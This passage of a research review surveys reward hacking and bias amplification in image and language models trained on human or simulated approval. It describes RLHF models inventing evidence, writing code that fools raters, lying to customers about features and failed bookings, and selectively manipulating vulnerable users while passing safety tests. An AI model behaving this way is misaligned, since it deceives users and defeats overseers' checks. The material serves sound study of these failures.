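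The "fidelity" result is the important one because someone who picks the better-looking face when asked about image quality has let an irrelevant feature affect the answer. The same choice would be correct if the question were about aesthetic preference.

There are two reasons for caution. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have given a face a high rating because they had just ranked it first. Photographs also differ in quality, and soft light and a good camera can improve both the face and the picture, in which case the ranking would be partly right. None of the photographs was labeled "blurry" in the dataset, but that rules out only one kind of flaw.

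### What this could do to a leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as Arena rank image generators by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points equal to one point of reward.

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard comparing real photographs with generated faces. They chose pictures so that the generated faces were more attractive in one version and the photographs in the other. They ran each version 10,000 times, with the comparisons in random order.

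| More attractive side | Attractiveness (real / generated) | Generated faces' lead, "fidelity" | Generated faces' lead, "aesthetic" | Generated faces' lead, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces | 34.1 / 67.9 | 117 | 131 | 124 |
| Real photographs | 63.5 / 53.7 | 3 | −24 | −12 |

A 124-point lead corresponds to winning about two thirds of the comparisons, and the photographs' 12-point lead in the second version corresponds to just under 52%.

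The difference in attractiveness is 34 points in the first version and only 10 in the second, so the second lead should be smaller even if attractiveness alone determined every vote. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead when both sides are equally attractive. Two results are too few to rely on, but they give no sign that participants saw the real photographs as better pictures. It is therefore uncertain whether attractiveness made people choose a picture they would otherwise have recognised as worse.

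Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard. Developers have a reason to exploit it, though they may do so only by accident. Of the 18 open-weight image models on Arena's leaderboard in August 2026, at least 10 had received some training on human preferences.

### Forty changes to a face

To find out whether existing reward models have the same bias as these 47 people, the team tested five public models that other groups had trained on large collections of other people's choices. The team started with 100 portraits and used software to change one attribute at a time, such as "young", "pale skin", "wearing lipstick" or "attractive". Changing 40 attributes at four strengths each produced 16,000 pictures. Each reward model scored every picture against the caption "a photo of a face".

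The table shows how closely the scores followed the strength of the "attractive" edit, and which attribute they followed most closely. The last two rows are controls, which Mannering and colleagues say were not trained on human preferences.

| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | attractive |
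| MPS | 0.49 | attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | not among its top five | heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | not among its top five | blond hair (0.37) |

CLIP is the more useful control. It learned to match pictures with captions, and PickScore and HPSv2 both started from it before being trained on human choices. Comparing them with CLIP is close to a before-and-after test, and it suggests that the human choices introduced the bias. LAION-Aesthetics is a poor control because, as *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out, it is meant to predict which pictures people find beautiful. Its correlation with attractiveness could also be as high as 0.31 without making its top five, and that is no lower than ImageReward's.

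When the editing software made a face more attractive, it may also have made other changes, such as making the face younger or the skin smoother. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3, whose training data included real photographs, on two sets of unedited photographs with attractiveness labels. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores was 0.35 in both sets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

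A further analysis used LASSO, a statistical method that predicts the score from all 40 attributes at once and drops the least useful ones as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next most useful attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. This makes it less likely that "attractive" predicts the score only because it correlates with another attribute on the list, such as youth. It could still correlate with lighting or camera quality, which are not on the list.

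ImageReward's bias may be weaker because of how its developers collected their data. They told raters to judge whether a picture matched the prompt, how faithful it looked and whether it was harmless, while PickScore's raters had to click the image "you personally prefer". This difference in wording fits the effect that wording had on the 47 participants. But ImageReward's raters also wrote descriptions and gave numerical ratings before ranking, and the model has a different underlying network, so the wording may not be the reason. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, and the other reward models' correlations mostly shrank.

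### From scores to generated faces

Optimising these scores should make generated faces more attractive, by the same covariance argument that applied to faces in clouds. To test this, Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 to score highly with HPSv2.1, and a portrait-only generator to score highly with PickScore. They measured attractiveness with software they had trained on human labels, which matched those labels 81% of the time on new photographs. Average attractiveness rose over three rounds of training in both generators. Faces also became younger and more often female, and PickScore training often turned non-white faces into white ones.

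A second experiment kept the generators' weights fixed and adjusted the random noise from which they start each picture. The method, called ReNO, changes this noise step by step to raise a reward model's score. The experiment used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average attractiveness of 5,000 pictures from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, which was worse at following the prompt to begin with, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1's scores also rose, although the new pictures matched the prompt less well.

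In a smaller test with 300 pictures and three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed the other way. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

The reward model HPSv2.1 may have learned its preference for attractive faces from people, but in the unattractive-face result, that preference affected its scores in a case where many people would not have applied it. HPSv2.1 is supposed to score both a picture's quality and how well the picture fits its prompt. A person who had asked for an unattractive face would probably notice that the picture showed an attractive one.

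This study addresses all three parts of the claim that models exploit a bias: people have it, reward models contain it, and optimisation amplifies it. The evidence connecting the first two is the weakest, because Mannering and colleagues did not check whether the people whose choices trained PickScore or HPSv2.1 favoured attractive faces when the images were otherwise equally good. The comparison with CLIP makes it likely that they did, but the reward models could have learned the bias from another pattern in the training data, such as attractive people being better drawn.

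### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from finished reward models. They replaced each score $S$ with

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the software's estimate of how attractive the face is. (These two $\beta$s are just fitted numbers, unrelated to optimisation pressure.) They chose them to minimise

$$\|S - \hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

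The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second uses mutual information, $I$, which is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its score. The weight of the second term relative to the first is $\lambda$.

The team fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more from each. For four reward models, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. The uncorrected correlations are much lower than those for the edited portraits, probably because ordinary generated pictures differ in many other ways that affect the score.

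The correction works only for known, measurable biases. It also removes from the score any genuine quality that correlates with attractiveness, such as good lighting, and errors in the software that estimates attractiveness affect the corrected scores. The test covered only scores, so it does not show whether a generator trained on the corrected scores would stop making faces more attractive.

### Errors that people do not share

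Reports of reward hacking in image models often mix exploits of human perception with mistakes that only the reward model makes.

Extra limbs and misshapen objects are the clearest examples of reward-model error. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several kinds of score. One came from HPS, a reward model trained on human choices, and another from an object detector, which checks whether the picture contains the requested objects. The HPS version produced vivid, over-saturated scenes, and the detector version produced simple ones with the objects in the centre. With every score they tried, the generator also produced impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and blended figures, such as a human body with a bear's head. Rater bias cannot explain these errors in the detector version,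 because the detector does not learn from anyone's preferences.

Hong and colleagues then compiled 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one picture free of such artefacts and the other not. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half, and LAION-Aesthetics in only 42%. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

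Their remedy, ArtifactReward, scores a picture by the probability that a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The team did not retrain the model, but used about 200 example pictures to search automatically for a better wording of the question. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 80% of the pairs, but the comparison favours it because it is the only one of these scores designed for this task.

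Adding ArtifactReward to the other scores during training made pictures more realistic, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows realism from 0 to 1 for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Score used in training | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
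| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Training on HPS alone made the larger model's pictures less realistic but improved the smaller model's, so artefacts do not always outweigh the benefits of training. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered GPT-4o's rating for beauty from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller model and from 0.65 to 0.58 for the larger one.

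Human judges saw a similar conflict between score and quality in a study from Tencent, the Chinese technology company. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used five methods to train the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 scores. Ten trained annotators and three experts judged the results on 500 prompts.

| Training method | Average HPSv2.1 score | Realism rated "excellent" | Overall rated "excellent" |
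|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The first four methods raised the score, but the judges gave fewer of the pictures top marks overall. SRPO, the team's own method, left the score unchanged and did far better with the judges.

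This looks like reward-model error, but that may depend on who judges the images. Trained annotators with written criteria check for glossy skin and exaggerated edges. The people whose quick choices trained HPSv2.1 may have liked some of that gloss, in which case the generator exploited a bias that careful judges do not share. Settling this would require showing the same pictures to both groups. Even among ordinary raters, agreement was only 65.7% in ImageReward's test data and 59.7% in the HPSv2 data.

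### Brightness and colour

Reward models also differ in the colours and lighting they reward. Shen, Yuan and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each gap, they generated 16 candidates, scored them with a reward model, and trained the generator to favour the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest-scoring one. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dim, simple ones with muted colours. Shen, Li and colleagues report that HPSv2 rewards reddish tones, PickScore rewards purple ones, and ImageReward rewards overexposure.

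HPSv2 and PickScore were both trained on human choices, but one gives higher scores to brighter pictures and the other to dimmer ones. If all raters shared a preference for bright or dim pictures, both models should have learned it, so at least one of these biases must come from something else. The two groups of raters may have had different tastes or seen different kinds of pictures.

The way developers train image generators probably makes the problem worse. A diffusion model sets the layout of a picture early and refines its colour and texture late. Many training methods adjust only the last few steps, because training on the whole process takes too much computation and can be unstable. This makes colour and smoothness the easiest things to change. When Shen, Li and colleagues trained FLUX on PickScore using only the last quarter of the process, annotators more often marked its pictures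 as the worst for faults such as excessive smoothness.

Whether a colour bias does harm also depends on the generator. The table shows the scores out of 100 that GPT-4 gave to two inpainting generators in the study by Shen, Yuan and colleagues.

| Reward model that picked the training pictures | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
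| Average ranking of all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so training with PickScore, which gives higher scores to muted colours, improved them more than training with HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plain and improved more with HPSv2. As BrushNet was trained on more data with HPSv2, its scores from other reward models kept rising, but the score GPT-4 gave it fell. The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small, and GPT-4 may have its own biases.

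### People nobody asked for

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to the example of faces in clouds. They turned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, into a reward model by training it on about 800,000 human comparisons. They then used its scores to train the same type of generator. Late in training, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any. Its pictures also drifted towards an anime or illustrated style when the prompt did not ask for realism.

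PickScore, used only as an outside check, at first rose along with the training score but later stalled or fell. A penalty for moving away from the base model delayed this, as it should in theory.

Liu, Yang and colleagues noticed that their reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. Raters may prefer such pictures because human figures attract attention. Or many prompts in the training data may have asked for people, so that pictures with a well-drawn person often won for good reason, and the reward model failed to learn that this depended on the prompt. The team published example pictures but no counts, and did not ask anyone to compare the same scene with and without the added figure, so it is unknown whether adding people exploits a human bias. The effect is not pareidolia, because the generator draws actual people.

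### Combining reward models

Using several reward models at once should help if each has its own quirks, and Shen, Yuan and colleagues found that it did. They ranked the candidates by all nine reward models and averaged the ranks. For both generators, this gave results close to those of the best single model, without requiring advance knowledge of which model suited which generator.

Other teams had less success. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the detector did not remove the artefacts or the over-saturation. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on weighted sums of four scores. With equal weights, only 12.7% of pictures improved on all four. In another run with all four scores, HPS caused over-saturation and vertical stripes after 200 steps. Ba and colleagues blame this partly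 on using one target score for every prompt. They argue that for some prompts no good picture scores that high, so the generator can get closer to the target only by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt and drops any reward model that starts to cause visible damage. With this method, 17.1% of pictures improved on all four scores, and human judges preferred its pictures to those from one of the weighted sums about 80% of the time.

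Considering which errors the reward models share makes these results easier to reconcile. Averaging a model that rewards bright pictures with one that rewards dim ones cancels much of both biases, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, just as it cannot remove a bias shared by all human raters. Most of the models that Hong and colleagues tested are barely sensitive to artefacts, so combining them helps little. HPSv2.1, HPSv3, PickScore and MPS all give higher scores to attractive faces, so their average would too.

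SRPO takes a different approach and compares a reward model with itself. It scores each picture twice, once with words such as "realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted style, such as "CG render", and trains on the difference. In reward models like HPSv2.1, the score measures how well a numerical description of the picture, $f(x)$, matches one of the text, so the difference is

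$$r = f(x) \cdot (C_{\text{wanted}} - C_{\text{unwanted}})$$

where each $C$ is the description of the prompt with the added words. A liking for red that is equally strong under both prompts cancels out. A bias that depends on the wording does not. If the reward model associates "realistic photo" with attractive people more than "CG render", SRPO would still make faces more attractive, and Shen, Li and colleagues did not test for this. Their judges also rated realism, the quality that the added words asked for, so part of SRPO's large advantage comes from having the right target.

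### Religious and awe-inspiring pictures

None of these experiments tested religious imagery. The 40 attributes in the face study include hats and necklaces but no halo, veil or cross, and no team compared a picture of a saint with an equally good picture of someone else. The experiments therefore do not show whether reward models have learned to favour signs of piety.

HPSv2's high scores for bright, intricate and vivid pictures don't show that raters preferred pictures that inspired awe. These qualities overlap with what people might call an "epic" style, but a photograph of a fruit market can have all three, and nobody measured whether raters felt awe.

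The method used for attractiveness would work for both piety cues and size, with edits that add a halo or make a mountain larger. For piety cues, the researchers would also need to know each rater's religion, since a religiously mixed group could hide the effect.

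## Training experiments with language models and human approval

Optimising a language model for approval can reward answers that agree with the reader, sound certain or look complete. Several teams have done this and found some evidence of all three effects. The most alarming results came from simulated users or from a training set-up that other researchers dispute. None of the experiments rewarded awe or a religious tone.

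### Agreement with the user

The best-known early analysis comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know what people had rewarded when they chose between two chatbot answers. They took 15,000 pairs from one of the company's datasets, and GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

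$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores split into 23 parts, one for each feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

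Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features of a winning answer, though not always the most predictive. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. These preferences were mild, as no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Still, a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, which in theory would raise the share of outputs with a feature from 10% to 27% at β = 5.

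Optimisation had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback on an argument to match the user's opinion, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, mistakes about poets and agreement with wrong suggestions both became rarer. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so training for approval cannot be its only source.

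The team also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually outscored the false answer, but the false answer won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore come from the reward model giving higher scores to answers that look complete. Each false answer was also the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test doesn't show what a chatbot normally writes. Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

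In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated justified from unjustified agreement in the same Anthropic dataset. In 8.8% of pairs, only the preferred answer agreed when it should not have, and in 6.4% only the rejected answer did. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% for Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% for Community Alignment. People also avoided answers that wrongly contradicted them. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer did so in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer in 2.2%. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

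The same team tested whether instructions to a judge could produce sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, which followed written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Another AI model had written the criteria without any mention of sycophancy, yet those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Training had widened this gap from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points. But the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

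### Wrong answers that look right

Raters short of time may approve whatever looks correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks where they could check whether answers were correct.

The first task came from QuALITY, a reading test. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task came from APPS, a programming benchmark. The model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

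For the reading task, the team trained two models, each on scores from a different reward model. One reward model had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
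|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. The false-positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 points in programming. Raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output, so a general shift in how readily they judged outputs correct would have affected both versions. They also did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

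The models learned several ways to persuade during training. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model produced plausible statistics and quotations, chose fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument, and made subtler reasoning errors.

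The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier version's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first.

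Wen and colleagues compared models trained on human approval with models trained on true correctness. The models trained on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the training signal caused the problem.

### A dispute about the set-up

The result may apply less to ordinary RLHF than it seems to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading model was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could not identify the right answer, and training could reward almost nothing except a plausible argument.

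Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. With the original settings, the score rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the model eventually chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the added text, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell. The choice of model or the reasoning step therefore also mattered.

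Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that the team had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document. The original paper did not mention either choice.

Nobody has repeated the part with human raters, so the finding that people approved more of the trained model's wrong answers still stands. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the programming experiment, where they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But 24 points should not be treated as the typical effect of RLHF. When correct answers could win approval, the model mostly learned to give them. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which better quality could outweigh the bonus for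 a face in a cloud.

### Ratings before the purchase arrives

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat does not yet know whether the product is any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this situation. The assistant saw a table of features for three products, while the customer saw at most the prices. A larger language model played the customer, deciding what to buy and which of two assistants it preferred. The researchers scored each outcome at up to 1 if the product met the customer's requirement, with less for overpaying, 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement.

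As training went on, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The assistant told one customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had that resolution, when neither did. When the simulated customers gave feedback only after learning how their purchases had turned out, training improved the score instead. The exploit therefore depended on collecting feedback too early, much as the robot hand's exploit depended on using a single camera.

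In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the trained assistants claimed about a feature the customer had asked for. The table shows how often one assistant claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
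| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the assistant had become confused, the team also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the probability that the assistant gives to a statement and whether it tells the customer that the statement is true. An index of 0 means that claims follow the probabilities exactly, or reverse them exactly as a consistent liar would. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The assistant could still pick out the truth when asked directly, but what it told customers depended less on it.

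### Empty and profound-sounding text

Training on satisfaction also changed the assistants' style. Liang and colleagues used a language model to label four kinds of misleading text: empty rhetoric, which sounds good but has no substance; weasel words, such as "many experts say"; paltering, which misleads with true statements; and claims without evidence. They report the following increases after training.

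| Kind of text | Shopping | 100 other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Empty rhetoric is the closest of these categories to profound-sounding prose. One of the team's examples praises a red car for its style, charm and adventure. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well customers chose, while paltering made their choices much worse. The labels are uncertain because people hardly agreed about which texts were misleading, though the AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. It is also unclear whether flowery language itself won approval or only appeared alongside the confident sales claims that did.

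An older study found that people can give empty text good ratings. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed students sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which software had assembled at random from impressive words. The students rated them 2.6 out of 5 for profundity on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. People who found such sentences more profound also tended to be more religious and to believe more in the paranormal.

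This supports the first part of the claim for profound-sounding text, since many people see depth in text that has none. But the students rated profundity rather than choosing the better of two answers, and someone who has asked a practical question, such as how to fix a tap, may find the same sentence irritating. The link with religious belief is a correlation, and it concerns vague spiritual language more than the imagery or doctrine of any religion. Nobody has trained a model on ratings like these.

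### Learning which users to mislead

Paid raters usually judge conversations that other people had. When a chatbot is trained on its own users' thumbs-up clicks, the person rating a conversation also wrote part of it, so the chatbot can learn to treat users differently based on what they write. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations.

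| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with a chatbot therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket, when the booking tool fails | Hearing no bad news | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
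| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

Not every user would reward a therapist chatbot for recommending drugs, so the team reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. The vulnerable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not require those particular hints.

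The theory of amplification explains why so few users are enough. Training optimizes the answer to each prompt separately, so a preference isn't diluted if the prompt reveals who holds it. Suppose that 2% of users are devout and choose a picture with a saint 73% of the time, as in the earlier example, while the rest are indifferent. If the prompts don't reveal which users are devout, training at β = 3 on everyone's choices raises the share of pictures with saints only from 10% to 10.5%. If they do, devout users get a saint in 69% of their pictures, and the others still get one in 10%. The overall share is then about 11%, so someone checking only the average would hardly notice the change.

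Williams and colleagues also found the harmful behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none in the model that targeted 2% of users. Adding conversations from safety datasets did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But adding them improved the test scores, which could make a harmful model look safe.

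The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini caught most obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

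*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found that good examples lose their effect during training. The models in this experiment were rewarded only for persuading another model. The team first gave them instructions on which strategies to avoid, or demonstrations of honest persuasion. Both helped at the start, but with continued training the models quickly returned to the forbidden strategies. They sometimes correctly listed what was forbidden in their written reasoning just before doing it.

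Chatbots can respond to clues about their users without special training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the person and the claim. The invented users' details included religion, but the 7-point figure is an average over all the users and does not isolate the effect of religion.

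### Simulated users and real ones

The researchers' instructions and the underlying model determine how simulated users behave. The experiment by Williams and colleagues therefore shows that if a model can recognise users who reward harmful answers, training can teach it to single them out and exploit them. It does not show how many real users would reward such answers. The team calls its advice scenario unrealistic and notes that testing real people would be costly and ethically difficult.

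They also argued that Wen and colleagues' study of human raters made their own results more credible. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, later co-wrote the critique of that study, which weakens this support. The critics accept that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems, and their objection concerns standard training with paid annotators.

Experiments with people confirm that flattery can win approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people consult an AI model about conflicts with others. People rated a sycophantic model's answers 0.38 points higher on the study's scale and were 0.51 points more willing to use the model again. It also made them 1.08 points surer that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict. In another experiment,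 described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, which suggests that many people do not recognise flattery as a fault.

These experiments measured approval but did not train a model on it. The two best-known cases of training on real users' reactions are Meta's use of heart reactions and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering. The goodbyes from Meta's model were far milder than encouragement to take drugs, but hearts were only part of the training signal, and harm to a small group might not show up in the published averages.

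The table shows where the approval came from in the main experiments and which leanings they tested.

| Experiment | Source of approval | Leaning tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Human choices, with some AI judgments | Agreement |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models trained on human judgments; easy tests for programs | Confidence and apparent completeness |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customers | Confident good news |
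| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Agreement and hidden failures |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | An AI judge with written criteria | Agreement |

### Awe and religious tone

The closest evidence on religion comes from a small part of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, in which annotators in the United States compared answers to users who had made a moral or personal claim based on faith or values. They preferred the more agreeable answer in 17.4% of the 138 comparisons and the less agreeable one in 18.1%. With so few comparisons, the true difference could easily be 10 points in either direction. The result also covers only agreement with the user, and an answer can sound reverent without agreeing with anyone.

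Sharma and colleagues' method could test tone by adding "grander" and "more religious" to the features that GPT-4 compares. Grandeur probably varies in many ordinary pairs of answers, so existing data might be enough. Religious language is likely to be much rarer. If it differed in 1% of the 15,000 pairs, the 150 useful comparisons would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the effect the team found for any feature.

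## Religious AI images on Facebook

In March 2024, AI-generated pictures known as "Shrimp Jesus", which had been spreading on Facebook, became famous well beyond it. They show Christ with arms and a torso made of shrimp. Pictures of this kind got huge numbers of reactions, and the people who posted them had a strong incentive to make more. It is uncertain whether religion caused the reactions, although people often cite the pictures as proof that AI content exploits religious feeling. Similar pages also did very well with pictures of kitchens, cakes and lonely old people.

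### The pages behind the pictures

The main evidence comes from DiResta and Goldstein (2024), *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*. They studied 125 Facebook pages (public profiles that anyone can follow), each of which had posted at least 50 AI-generated images.

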